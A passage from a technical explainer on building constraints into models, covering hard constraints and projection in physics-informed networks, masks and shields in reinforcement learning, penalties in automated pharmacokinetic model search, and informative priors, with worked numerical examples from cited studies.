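| Distillation column, six rules | 0.00000004 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| Blending streams that contain sulphur | 67.8 | 71.3 | 92.3 |
| The curve y = x², with the rule y ≤ x | 0.028 | 0.965 | 0.986 |

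Projection kept the average violation at about 0.00001 or less in all six tasks, while the penalty left violations between 0.008 and 29. But projection reduced the error in only three tasks.

The two distillation results suggest why. With four rules, the simulated data obeyed them almost exactly, and projection helped. With six rules, the ordinary network reproduced the data almost perfectly but broke the rules by 0.24 on average, so the data probably broke them too. Iftakher and colleagues acknowledge that raw data may not satisfy the known physics. A network then can't both match the data and obey the rules, and the error alone doesn't show whether the data or the rules are wrong.

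A hard rule can also make a good answer difficult to find. *Reliability-Aware Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared soft penalties with built-in boundary or periodic conditions on six problems. The errors are relative, so 0.01 means about 1%.

| Problem | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation, rapidly varying solution | 0.0018 | 0.368 |
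| Burgers' equation, corrupted starting data | 0.0007 | 0.0017 |
| Smooth travelling wave | 0.0057 | 0.0044 |
| Travelling wave with a steep front | 0.488 | 0.0033 |
| Poisson equation, mixed boundary conditions | 0.114 | 0.035 |
| Poisson equation, several overlapping waves | 0.625 | 0.616 |

In the first problem, the hard version had about 200 times the error of the soft version, even though the exact solution satisfies the boundary condition. The hard version writes the solution as u = 1 + x(1 − x)·v, and the network learns v. The solution stays between 0.2 and 1.8, but to match it at the start, v has to run from about 10 near one end to −10 near the other, with several swings in between. The network therefore has to learn a much more extreme function than the solution itself. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues added a second network that rescales v from place to place, which cut the error to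 0.005, but the soft version was still more accurate.

The large gain for the steep front is less impressive than it looks because the hard network received the sine and cosine of x − t as inputs, where x is position and t is time. These make the prediction periodic, but they also encode the wave's speed, which the soft network had to learn. The gain on the Poisson equation with mixed boundaries may be unreliable, since the same hard method had an error of 0.116 in another set of runs in the paper.

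Toma, Ganapathisubramani and Symon (2026), in *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network*, report a clearer benefit. Their network reconstructs the air flow around a stalled wing from scattered velocity data. Air in contact with a solid surface doesn't move relative to it, so the predicted velocity there should be zero. With a soft penalty for violating this condition, the network wrongly predicted almost the same surface pressure all around the wing. With their "hard" version of the condition, the predicted pressure largely matched a detailed simulation over the rear four-fifths of the wing, although the network had received no pressure data from that simulation.

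The quotation marks are there because the method doesn't remove every wrong answer. It gives each point on the surface its own multiplier and adjusts the multipliers during training to enforce the rule more firmly. This cut the velocity at the surface by a factor of up to 100 but not to zero, and the pressure near the front of the wing was still wrong. The method also needs more time and memory, so Toma and colleagues used it only for the wing's surface. They kept the measurements as soft terms because measurements contain noise.

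### Limits on single actions and limits on averages

In reinforcement learning, the forbidden answers are usually actions, and an *action mask* removes them before the policy chooses. Suppose a dosing policy would give 0, 50, 100 or 200 mg with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, but the patient's kidneys are too weak for 200 mg. The mask sets the probability of 200 mg to zero and rescales the others to 17%, 33% and 50%. Masking works well when the current situation alone is enough to determine which actions are forbidden.

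A *shield* checks each action the policy chooses before it is carried out. It usually predicts the action's result and substitutes a safer action if that result would break a rule. Suppose a patient's drug level is 12 mg/L and must stay below 20, and the shield's model predicts that each 100 mg adds 5 mg/L. A dose of 200 mg would bring the level to 22, so the shield replaces it with 100 mg, which should bring it to 17. But if the prediction is wrong and 100 mg actually adds 10 mg/L in this patient, the replacement dose also brings the level to 22.

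A shield must also check far enough ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. A shield that checks only for a collision within the next second will let the car keep its speed until it is about 20 metres from a wall, by which point no available action can prevent a crash.

A *constrained Markov decision process* limits the policy as a whole. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. The constrained version adds a cost for each step, such as 1 for a toxic drug level and 0 otherwise. The problem is then:

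maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, E means the average over many runs, d is the limit, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later steps less weight. If R and C are the two averages, a common method maximizes R − λ(C − d), where the multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. The software raises λ when the policy's average cost is above d and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average cost is below d. If λ were fixed, this would be an ordinary penalty.

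For example, a mild treatment earns 6 points of benefit and never causes a toxic episode. A strong treatment earns 10 points but causes one toxic episode in 20% of patients. The limit is an average of 0.1 episodes per patient. With a penalty of 20 points per episode, the strong treatment is worth 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6, the same as the mild one. With a smaller penalty, the best policy gives everybody the strong treatment, and with a larger one, it gives everybody the mild treatment. The best policy within the limit gives each treatment to half the patients, for an average benefit of 8.

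That policy meets the limit exactly, yet about 100 of every 1,000 patients have a toxic episode. The limit would also allow a policy under which 10 patients in 1,000 have ten episodes each. Limiting an average makes sense for a budget or total emissions, where a good day can offset a bad one, but it doesn't protect individual patients. If no patient may have a toxic episode, the designer can set the limit d to zero, because a cost that is never negative averages zero only if it practically never occurs. A mask or shield is usually more direct.

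While the software is still adjusting λ, the policy can exceed even the average limit. That matters little in a simulator, but it could harm people if the policy learns on real patients.

### Limits in clinical models

The simplest clinical constraint is a dose cap. If a formula gives 260 mg and the cap is 200 mg, the software recommends 200 mg. The designer has to choose the right quantity to cap, since a limit of 200 mg per dose still allows 1,200 mg a day if the software can recommend six doses.

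A natural rule for survival curves in drug appraisals is that patients with a serious disease shouldn't die at a lower rate than other people of their age. The earlier log-logistic example eventually breaks this rule. Its hazard has fallen to about 4% a year by year 30, when patients who started at 65 would be 95, an age at which roughly a quarter of people die each year. An analyst can fix this by using the higher of the model's hazard and the general population's hazard at each age.

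This rule removes an absurd tail, but it doesn't determine which curve to use. At ten years, the log-logistic hazard is still about 11% a year, well above the general rate at 75, so the rule leaves that curve unchanged up to then. It also permits the much less optimistic exponential curve.

Another common rule is that risk must be *monotone* in some factor, meaning that it never falls, or never rises, as the factor increases. Suppose the death rates in four equally large groups, from mild to severe disease, are 4%, 7%, 5% and 12%. Averaging the two middle groups removes the dip and gives the closest rates that never fall, which are 4%, 6%, 6% and 12%. If the dip was noise, this is probably an improvement. The same rule would be wrong for blood pressure or body temperature, where both low and high values can be dangerous.

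A monotone rule can correct the direction of an effect without correcting its size. In the made-up pneumonia example, the recorded death rates were 5% with asthma and 10% without it. Suppose a tenth of the patients have asthma and the analyst requires that asthma never lower the predicted risk. The best-fitting model then gives both groups a risk of 9.5%. The asthma patients no longer look safer than the rest, but 9.5% is still well below the 15% risk they would face without intensive care.

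Neural models of drug levels can also produce impossible results, such as negative concentrations. Issa, Sahota and colleagues, in *ConstrainNODE-PK*, a 2026 conference abstract, exclude these for drugs that patients receive by injection into a vein. They describe the concentration after a single unit of drug as:

g(t) = (1/V) · (w₁e^(−λ₁t) + w₂e^(−λ₂t) + …) · e^(−s(t))

V is positive, the weights w are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the rates λ (not multipliers here) are positive. A neural network supplies s(t), which the software builds by adding up positive amounts over time so that it never decreases. Every factor is therefore positive and never increases, so the concentration stays above zero and falls after each injection. For repeated doses, the model sums the curves from all injections.

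In a simulated test, the researchers trained models on patients who took a drug once a day, then had them predict concentrations for three doses a day. The constrained model's 95% prediction range contained 95.6% of the concentrations. An unconstrained neural model had fitted the original data acceptably, but its range contained only 49.8%. A conventional model achieved 94.9%, though the researchers had given it the correct structure. This is good evidence that the constraints as a package help with new dosing schedules, but it doesn't show which of them mattered.

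These rules don't suit every drug. After a patient takes a tablet, the concentration rises before it falls, so a model that only allows it to fall would be wrong. Adding up the curves assumes that twice the dose gives twice the concentration, which is not true once the body is removing the drug as fast as it can.

### Rules that conflict or are wrong

Reasonable rules can together exclude every answer. If treating an infection requires at least 100 mg of a drug and the patient's kidneys allow at most 80 mg, no dose satisfies both rules, so the *feasible set* (the set of permitted answers) is empty. Gallacher and colleagues' 25% limit likewise excluded every survival curve in some runs.

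If the rules permit no answer, it can be useful for the software to report this so that the doctor can consider another drug. Returning a number anyway is dangerous. Iftakher and colleagues assume that their rules are compatible, and their projection layer stops after a set number of steps. If no permitted answer exists, such a method can still produce an output that looks normal, so the software should check how far the output violates the rules before anyone uses it.

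A single wrong rule is harder to detect, because the software still finds an answer and reports no violation. In the junction example, suppose the inflow meter reads 10 but the true flow is 12. The network's prediction of 7 and 5 could be correct, but projection would change it to 6 and 4.

The last row of the KKT-HardNet table shows the same problem on a larger scale. The data came from y = x² with x between 1 and 2, where y is always larger than x, but the rule required y to be no larger than x. Iftakher and colleagues present this as a demonstration of inequality constraints and call the errors comparable, but the error with projection was 36 times that of the ordinary network. The best permitted prediction is y = x everywhere, which gives an error of about 1.03 on average. Projection had an error of 0.99 on the held-out points, so its predictions must have been almost entirely on the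 limit. A million more data points would only have pinned them there more precisely. (The penalty did nearly as badly, so softening a rule doesn't help if the penalty is strong enough.)

### Reading an answer on the boundary

Even a correct limit makes estimates pile up at the limit. Suppose every patient's true clearance is 80 L/h, the ceiling is 90 and the standard error is 40. About 40% of the estimates will be above 90, and the software will report 90 for all of them. Each of those estimates moves closer to the truth, but the average over all patients falls to about 69 because the ceiling reduces large overestimates without changing the underestimates. A researcher who averages the results will therefore underestimate a typical patient's clearance.

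When an answer lies exactly on a limit, the limit has stopped the data or the reward from pushing it further. The reason may be harmless, such as noisy data or a best answer that really is at the limit, as when no water flows through a closed pipe. But the rule may also be wrong, or the objective may leave something out, as in the tumour example.

The simplest check is to remove the rule, refit and report both answers. In the clearance example, the estimate is 90 with the ceiling and 120 without it. If the standard error is 40, noise can easily explain the gap. If it is 10, the ceiling worsens the fit enough that somebody should check the ceiling, the measurements and the model.

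The multiplier gives similar information without a second fit. It shows how quickly the objective would improve if the limit were loosened. At the ceiling of 90, the multiplier is about 0.04 per L/h when the standard error is 40, and 0.6 when it is 10. In the toxicity example, the multiplier of 20 means allowing 10 more episodes per 1,000 patients would raise the average benefit by 0.2 points. Doctors and patients can then discuss whether that trade is acceptable.

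For a policy with a mask or shield, the equivalent is a record of how often the safeguard changes the action. If a shield changes one decision in 10,000, it is probably catching rare mistakes. If it changes a third of them, that suggests the reward favours actions the designers consider unsafe, or that the shield is too strict.

An engineer can keep clearance below 90 by writing it as 90 / (1 + e^(−z)) and letting the software choose z. The answer then never reaches 90, but it can be 89.97 if z is large enough. A check for answers exactly equal to the limit would miss this, so the software should also flag answers very close to it.

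## Penalties that make implausible answers cost more

A penalty keeps every candidate available but makes some of them more expensive. The software minimizes a sum:

score = objective + weight × violation

The violation measures how far a candidate breaks a rule, and it is zero for candidates that satisfy the rule. The weight sets how much better a candidate must fit to offset each unit of violation. If the weight is 2, a candidate with one unit of violation must fit more than 2 points better than a candidate with none to rank above it. A weight of zero removes the penalty, and a very large weight has almost the same effect as a hard constraint.

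In the clearance example, the objective is minus twice the log-likelihood. Two points on that scale correspond to a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood, and 10 points to a factor of about 150. (A penalty in these units is mathematically equivalent to a prior.)

How the penalty grows also matters. The table compares the squared penalty from that example with two others.

| Penalty for a clearance above 90 L/h | Recommendation, standard error 40 | Recommendation, standard error 10 |
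|---|---|---|
| Squared: ((clearance − 90) / 20)² | 96 L/h | 114 L/h |
| Linear: 0.1 points for each L/h over | 90 L/h | 115 L/h |
| Flat: 2 points for any excess | 90 L/h | 120 L/h |

A squared penalty is almost zero just above the limit, so the answer always ends up a little over. With the linear penalty, the answer stays at exactly 90 as long as going 1 L/h higher improves the fit by less than 0.1 points, which is true when the standard error is 40 but not when it is 10. The flat penalty is the same for a clearance of 91 as for one of 900, so once exceeding the limit improves the fit by more than the penalty, the software returns 120, as if there were no rule.

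All three penalties give way to better data, because the log-likelihood adds up over the observations while the penalty stays the same size.

### Equations as penalties

The *loss* of a physics-informed neural network is the weighted sum of errors that training minimizes. Becerra-Zuniga, Lacasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data*, write it with a single weight, α, between 0 and 1:

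L = α × (average squared violation of the equation) + (1 − α) × (average squared errors at the measurements and boundaries)

Software can check the equation anywhere, even where nobody has taken measurements, so engineers choose many points at which to check it, called *collocation points*. In their simpler experiment, Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues used 1,000 collocation points and only four measurements.

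The metal rod from earlier shows why the terms compete. The heat equation requires a straight line between the temperatures at its ends, which puts the middle at 50°C. Suppose a thermometer in the middle reads 53°C. Any curve must either bend, which violates the equation, or miss the reading. If the network can only bend the line into a parabola, the best curve passes through 50.05°C when both terms have equal weight and 51.8°C when the equation gets only 1% of the weight.

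Those figures assume that the engineer measures length in metres. In centimetres, the curvature value is 10,000 times smaller, so its square adds almost nothing to the loss, and equal weights give 53.0. The rod is the same, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues note more generally that the equation term depends on derivatives, so a small but rapid wiggle in the prediction can produce an enormous violation.

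Early users of these networks mostly set the weights by hand, and training could fail because one term dominated the others. Newer methods adjust the weights during training. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues used one that divides each error Lᵢ by 2σᵢ², adds log σᵢ, and learns σᵢ along with the network's own weights. For a given error, the best σᵢ² equals Lᵢ, so each term effectively becomes half the logarithm of its error. A 10% cut in the equation error then counts as much as a 10% cut in the measurement error, whatever the units. In their tests, this method matched or slightly beat the trade-offs they found by trying many fixed weights.

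Bad scaling is therefore less of an obstacle than it used to be, but automatic weighting can't determine whether the equation or the thermometer is wrong. In the rod example, the logarithmic score falls without limit as the curve approaches either the straight line or the reading of 53. The starting point would determine which one training reaches.

### The consistency barrier

To measure what happens when data and equation disagree, Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues added a term to Burgers' equation so that a formula they chose was the exact solution. They trained networks on simulated data of varying quality. The errors below are root-mean-square differences from the exact solution.

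| Training data | Error in the data | Error of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse simulation (81 grid points) | 0.28 | 0.097 |
| Medium simulation (641 grid points) | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| Fine simulation (7,121 grid points) | 0.0000035 | 0.0000053 |
| Exact solution | 0 | 0.0000066 |

The equation removed about two-thirds of the error with coarse data and about half with medium data. Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues call the remaining error the *consistency barrier*, a limit on accuracy caused by the mismatch between the data and the equation. With fine data, the limit disappears and the network does about as well as it does with perfect data.

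They also varied the weight α. With the fine data, the network could match the measurements almost perfectly, with a squared error of around 10⁻¹¹. With the coarse data, the squared error never fell much below 0.001, and even then the network violated the equation much more. An engineer who suspects a conflict between the measurements and the equation can therefore try several weights. If the network can fit both very well at the same time, they are probably compatible.

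In this experiment, the errors were always in the data because the researchers had designed the equation to be correct. With real measurements, the equation can be wrong instead. If something is heating the middle of the rod and it really is at 53°C, a heavy weight on the equation will hide the heat source.

More measurements won't necessarily outweigh the penalty. The loss averages over measurements, so a thousand thermometers that all read 53 in the middle of the rod count no more than one. In the clearance example, by contrast, a thousand extra samples would overwhelm the penalty. An engineer who wants the same effect here must increase the weight on the data as measurements accumulate.

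### Physics rules that didn't improve accuracy

Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much several physics rules contribute to predicting the temperature of a student office in Syracuse, New York. The models predicted the temperature up to 24 hours ahead. The baseline was an LSTM, a standard neural network for time series, with no built-in physics. The alternatives added up to three things:

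- a structure based on the heat balance of the room
- an extra term in the loss, which penalized errors in how much the temperature changed from one quarter of an hour to the next
- a hard constraint that more heating must raise the predicted temperature and more cooling must lower it

The researchers trained each model 30 times on each of five amounts of data, from 7 to 300 days, and tested it on a month of held-out data. They measured each rule's value by how much adding it reduced the logarithm of the error. The median gain in accuracy was zero. The LSTM was generally a little more accurate than the models with physics rules. In one two-week example, its average error was 0.38°C, compared with 0.41°C for the model with all three rules.

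The results were very different when Jiang and colleagues varied the model's input from 4 kW of cooling to 4 kW of heating and checked whether the predicted temperature moved in the right direction. Models with the hard constraint never failed this test, but the LSTM often did, and its violations grew as it received more training data. In one example, the LSTM's predictions matched the measured temperatures but barely differed between heating and cooling. A control system that used this model to plan would treat turning the heating off as having no effect on comfort.

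The extra loss term mostly made the predicted responses worse. This is only weak evidence against penalties in general, because the term rewarded a pattern the researchers thought helpful rather than agreement with a physical law. Jiang and colleagues suggest that penalties based on physical equations can also backfire if their weights are badly balanced or the boundary conditions aren't known precisely.

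They then used the full model as a simulator to train a reinforcement learning controller, which cut the office's heating and cooling load by about 31% compared with a conventional controller. They didn't train a second controller on the LSTM, so this result doesn't show that the physics rules caused the saving. The test of responses is still a good reason to include the hard constraint, even though held-out accuracy alone would have favoured leaving it out.

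### A search through 12,672 drug models

A penalty can also replace a specialist who reviews each fitted model and rejects implausible ones. In *A machine learning approach to population pharmacokinetic modelling automation* (2025), Richardson, Irurzun Arana and colleagues used such a penalty in an automated search for models of drugs that patients swallow or inject under the skin. The 12,672 candidate models are distinct combinations of choices about 17 features, such as the number of compartments, how the drug enters the blood, and which parameters vary from patient to patient.

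Standard software fits a candidate model to the blood samples and returns a measure of fit based on minus twice the log-likelihood. The search adds two penalties to this measure and looks for the lowest total. The *complexity penalty* is 10 points for each estimated parameter, with further points for extra absorption stages. Richardson and colleagues call this an AIC penalty, but AIC adds only 2 points per parameter.

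The *abnormality penalty* applies to estimates that a specialist would distrust: parameters with a large standard error relative to their value, those that seem to vary enormously between patients, and some about which individual patients' samples contain little information. In the results, a relative standard error of 10% for a main parameter, such as a volume or clearance, added almost no penalty, while 15% added about 5 points and 34% added 28. A variability of 121% between patients added no penalty, but 190% added 82 points.

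The researchers tested the search on simulated data for the cancer drug ribociclib and on real trial data for four other drugs. An earlier conference abstract by Richardson, Irurzun-Arana and colleagues, *Automating Population Pharmacokinetic Model Development using Machine Learning*, gives the overall results. The searches took less than 48 hours on average, and each fitted fewer than 3% of the candidate models. The winning models shared an average of 15 of 17 features with published models and fitted slightly better.

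The penalty of 82 points comes from the winning model for olaparib, another cancer drug. The search could have avoided those points, and another 10 for the parameter, by fixing that parameter's variability at 15%. It kept the abnormal value, so fixing the variability presumably worsened the fit by more than 90 points. A hard limit at, say, 150% would have ruled this model out. The penalty still allowed the model to win because of its better fit, but a specialist should look at why the estimate is so high.

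### What happened without the abnormality penalty

Richardson and colleagues then repeated the searches with only the complexity penalty. All five chose models with abnormal estimates.

| Drug | Patients | Abnormal result |
|---|---|---|
| Ribociclib (simulated data) | 96 | Relative standard error of 564% for the variability of the absorption rate |
| Camizestrant | 184 | Variability of 707% in the duration of absorption |
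| Osimertinib | 270 | Variability of 536% in the absorption rate |
| Olaparib | 296 | Variability of 426% in the duration of absorption and 283% in a volume |
| Tezepelumab | 106 | Variability estimates close to zero, which caused numerical problems |

In the camizestrant model, one phase of absorption typically lasts about 10 minutes. With a variability of 707%, the usual formula implies a range of 13 seconds to 8 hours for the middle 95% of patients.

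None of these absurd-looking results is biologically impossible in the way that a liver clearance above liver blood flow would be. They are mostly a sign that the model has parameters the blood samples can't determine. Ribociclib is the clearest case, because the standard error is more than five times the estimate. Tezepelumab's near-zero estimates also suggest a model with more parameters than the data support. The other three cases are less clear, because the standard errors of the extreme variabilities were only 7% to 22%. In those models, the parameter probably accounted for differences between patients that the model had no better way to describe.

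The abnormality penalty contains very little physiology. It does not penalize the values of the main parameters, so a clearance of 500 L/h would receive no penalty as long as its standard error was small. This makes the penalty easy to reuse for different drugs, but someone still has to compare the selected values with organ blood flows and earlier studies.

The comparison is also somewhat circular. Removing a penalty on abnormal estimates produced abnormal estimates. This shows that the complexity penalty can't prevent them, even at five times AIC's rate, but it doesn't show that the penalized models make better predictions for new patients.

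### Whether penalties find the true model

Simulated data can test this more directly. Huang, Standing and Kloprogge (2023), in *Development and Exploration of Exhaustive, Stepwise and Heuristic Algorithms*, generated patients from known models with one, two or three compartments, then fitted every model in their search space. The model with the lowest AIC matched every component of the true model in only 29% of cases, and BIC did no better.

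They then added a flat penalty of 10,000 points for each relative standard error above 20%, each sign that individual patients' data were uninformative, and each suspiciously small estimate of measurement noise. The success rate rose to 71%. The number of compartments was right in 96% of cases, up from 58% with AIC alone.

No realistic improvement in fit can offset a 10,000-point penalty, so the software effectively ranks models by the number of rules they break and uses AIC only to settle ties. This is more useful than a hard constraint when every candidate breaks a rule, because the software still returns the one that breaks the fewest.

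The test also favoured the penalty. The researchers appear to have measured these rates on data whose sampling times were chosen to make the parameters easy to estimate, so the true model would seldom have broken the rule about standard errors. With only a few samples per patient, the true model may have a relative standard error of 30%, and a 10,000-point penalty would then put it behind a simpler, wrong model. Huang and colleagues caution that the penalty may need revision for other kinds of model and data.

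In their later *Fitness functions for automated population pharmacokinetic modelling* (2026), Huang, Fidler and colleagues use gentler penalties and distinguish mild from severe violations. They varied the penalty for a mild violation from 10 to 100 points and measured how often the best-scoring model had the right components. Throughout that range, the compartment structure was right in roughly 85% to 90% of cases, and the pattern of variability between patients in about 76% to 81%. Changing the cut-offs for acceptable noise and correlation estimates made almost no difference. If this holds for real data, a modeller only needs a penalty weight of roughly the right size.

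The group has also released free software, which Huang, Standing and colleagues describe in *A framework for nlmixr2auto* (2026). Its default score is BIC plus stepped penalties. Users can change which diagnostics count and how heavily. Huang's manual page, *fitness*, lists eight kinds of penalty, including one for parameters outside limits that the user supplies. Users could use this penalty to apply the physiological limits missing from Richardson and colleagues' penalty.

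With so many settings, two careful users can get different models from the same patient data. *Evaluation of automatic model development tools pyDarwin and Pharmpy* (2026) compared two other search programs on clinical data and found that the choice of program can considerably affect the selected model's structure, much as the choice of human modeller does.

### Penalizing unsafe treatment

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system for *sepsis*, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. It learned from intensive care patients' records to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care, so it did not directly penalize dangerous doses.

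In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) drew up four rules from medical literature and expert opinion, two against giving too little treatment and two against giving too much. They counted how often the doctors in the records broke each rule. Blood pressures are averages over the heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

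| Situation | Hazardous decision | Decision points in this situation | How often doctors did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high central venous pressure | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

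The researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the records broke a rule, then retrained the system. Unsafe recommendations fell from 20,079 to 18,929, out of 984,269 decision points. The doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions.

Festor and colleagues emphasize that the retrained system is 12% less likely than the doctors to break a rule. But it is only 6% less likely to do so than the original AI Clinician. A mask that blocked the four kinds of decision could have removed all the unsafe recommendations, since each rule depends on quantities already in the records.

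The size of the penalty determines when the system will break a rule. Suppose survival earns 100 points, death loses 100, and breaking a rule loses 30. Because survival and death differ by 200 points, a policy that maximizes expected reward will break the rule whenever doing so raises the estimated chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. That threshold might be sensible if the system's estimates of survival were reliable. If they are distorted, as the estimates for asthma patients with pneumonia were, the system may break the rule for a benefit that doesn't exist.

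### Why the two values aren't comparable

Festor and colleagues also used the recorded decisions and outcomes to estimate each policy's *value*, its average total reward. The estimates were 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained system and 0 for the doctors. These figures may not be enough to conclude that the safety rules reduced performance by 9.5 points, or that the reduction was small because 90 is still high.

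The two systems had different rewards, so neither conclusion follows. Unlike the value of 99.5, the value of 90 includes deductions for broken rules. If the original policy broke a rule about once for every three patients, scoring it with the new reward would lower its value by 30 / 3 = 10 points, without any change in treatment or survival. Festor and colleagues point out that the extra penalties should lower the value. The fall could come entirely from the change in scoring or partly from worse treatment.

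A fair comparison would report each policy's expected survival, without deductions, and how often it breaks the rules. The survival figure would still be uncertain because nobody has treated patients according to either policy. On the scale assumed above, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, which is hard to believe for sepsis in intensive care.

### When doctors break the rules

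Doctors broke two of the four rules in more than half of the relevant cases. This could mean untreated low blood pressure is a widespread failure of care, due to time pressure or lack of staff. It could also mean the rules leave out something doctors know.

Festor and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients whose organs were working better and who had less lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They may have judged that these patients could tolerate the low pressure. The records probably also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude them. Experts don't agree on a threshold for low blood pressure, and central venous pressure is a poor measure of whether a patient needs fluid.

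The retrained system recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. This is an improvement if the doctors had neglected these patients, but if they had good reasons to wait, the penalty trains the system to recommend a powerful drug that the patients don't need.

The same 30-point penalty applied to all four rules, but the rules don't deserve equal confidence. Doctors gave the maximum vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure only 2.5% of the time, which suggests that they largely agree with that rule. There are exceptions, such as some patients with bleeding around the brain, whose blood pressure doctors raise deliberately. The designers should ask specialists to review a sample of the cases before heavily penalizing violations of a rule that doctors break half the time.

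### Choosing the weight

Festor and colleagues chose a penalty of 30 points by trial and error, because it was enough to change the policy. That ensures the penalty has an effect, but the right size depends on how much harm a violation does and how reliable the rule is. It is better to start by translating the penalty into a trade that a specialist can judge. A doctor can't judge whether 30 points is too many, but can judge whether a 15-point gain in the chance of survival would justify leaving very low blood pressure untreated. Similarly, a drug modeller can decide how much better a model must fit before a relative standard error of 34% is acceptable.

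The designer can then try a range of weights around that value. In the clearance example with a standard error of 40, replacing the 20 in the squared penalty with 40 raises the recommendation from 96 to 105 L/h, and replacing it with 10 lowers it to 92 L/h. The dose at the highest value is about 14% larger than at the lowest. That difference may not matter for a drug with a wide safety margin, but where it does, the user should know that the answer depends on the weight. In *Multi-objective Optimization for Population Pharmacokinetic (PopPK) Model Selection Using NSGA-II and pyDarwin*, Li, Mazur and colleagues instead propose optimizing several criteria at once, which gives the user a set of trade-offs to choose from.

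The office study shows that the lowest error on held-out data is not always a reliable guide to choosing the penalty weight. The test should resemble the intended use. A controller should be tested by changing the inputs it will control, and a survival model by predicting years that weren't used to fit it.

Whoever sets the penalty's weight should also set it before seeing which answer ranks first. Otherwise, a company could adjust the weight until its preferred survival curve ranks first. Publishing the weight, the reason for it and the answers that rank first at half and double that weight would make this much harder.

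## Informative priors, and how accurate they must be to help

A penalty's weight is easier to choose when the designer can read it as a probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

−2 log(posterior) = −2 log(likelihood) − 2 log(prior) + constant

The first term on the right is the usual measure of fit, and the second acts as a penalty. A penalty of P points therefore has the same effect as a prior that makes a candidate e^(−P/2) times as probable as an unpenalized one. A squared penalty corresponds to a normal prior, a linear penalty to a prior that falls off exponentially, and a hard constraint, like the clearance ceiling, to a prior of zero for any candidate that violates it.

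Translating a penalty into a prior can show how strong the penalty is. When Richardson and colleagues charged drug models 10 points per parameter, they were in effect assuming that each extra parameter made a model 150 times less likely to be right. The 10,000 points that Huang and colleagues added for each broken rule amount to multiplying a model's prior probability by a number with more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point.

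Minimizing a penalized score finds only the peak of the posterior and ignores its width. (With the hard ceiling in the clearance example and a standard error of 40, the peak is at 90 L/h but the posterior mean is about 67.)

### Cromwell's rule

*Cromwell's rule* is never to give zero probability to something that could be true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

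Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a flow meter is faulty. The engineer then runs several independent checks, and each result is ten times as likely from a faulty meter as from a working one. After six checks, the odds are about even. After nine, they are 1,000 to 1 that the meter is faulty. If the engineer had started with a probability of zero, no number of checks would have raised it.

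The rule sets no limit on how small a nonzero probability can be. A 10,000-point penalty satisfies the rule only formally, because it would take more than 2,000 such checks to overcome.

A prior can assign zero probability to impossible outcomes, such as a liver removing more than all of the drug that reaches it. But the rule has to apply to the right quantity. The prior can rule out negative values for a drug's true concentration, but not for a laboratory's reading, which can fall below zero because the laboratory subtracts a noisy background signal.

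In practice, every Bayesian analysis breaks Cromwell's rule somewhere, because it considers a limited set of models. An analyst who assumes that a meter's error is constant gives zero probability to a drifting error. The posterior can't correct that assumption, however much data there is, so somebody has to check the model from outside.

An engineer can enforce a rule without treating it as certain by giving it a tolerance. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) treats a rule as a noisy measurement and defines the tolerance as the variance of the noise. In the earlier junction example, 10 kg of water entered each minute and a network predicted outflows of 7 and 5 kg. If each prediction has a variance of 1, the method lowers each predicted outflow by 2 / (2 + tolerance). A tolerance of zero gives 6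 and 4, the same result as projection. A tolerance of 2 gives 6.5 and 4.5, and a tolerance of 100 leaves the predictions almost unchanged.

Using data from a simulated lithium-ion battery, the network learned a tolerance of about 0.00001 for the law relating the voltages and 0.14 for the energy balance. Marsh and colleagues conclude that the method can learn how strictly to enforce each rule. This is convincing for the voltage law. For the energy balance, however, the logarithm of the tolerance had a learned mean of −1.99 and a standard deviation of 1.00, while its prior had a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the data seem to have provided almost no information about that tolerance.

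### How accurate a prior must be

A prior can make an estimate worse even if it allows every possible value. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a thermometer's offset, the amount by which it reads too high, and compares the thermometer n times with an accurate reference. Each comparison has random noise with standard deviation s. The engineer's prior for the offset is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation t. The true offset is d, so the prior's mean is off by d.

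Without a prior, the estimate is the average of the n comparisons, and its mean squared error is s²/n. With the prior, the estimate is a weighted average of the data and zero. The data get a weight of w = nt² / (s² + nt²), and the prior gets the rest. The estimate now has two sources of error: the prior pulls it off target by (1 − w)d, and the noise contributes a variance of w²s²/n. Adding the square of the first to the second gives a mean squared error of:

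(s⁴d² + ns²t⁴) / (s² + nt²)²

The prior helps if this is no more than s²/n. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves a simple condition:
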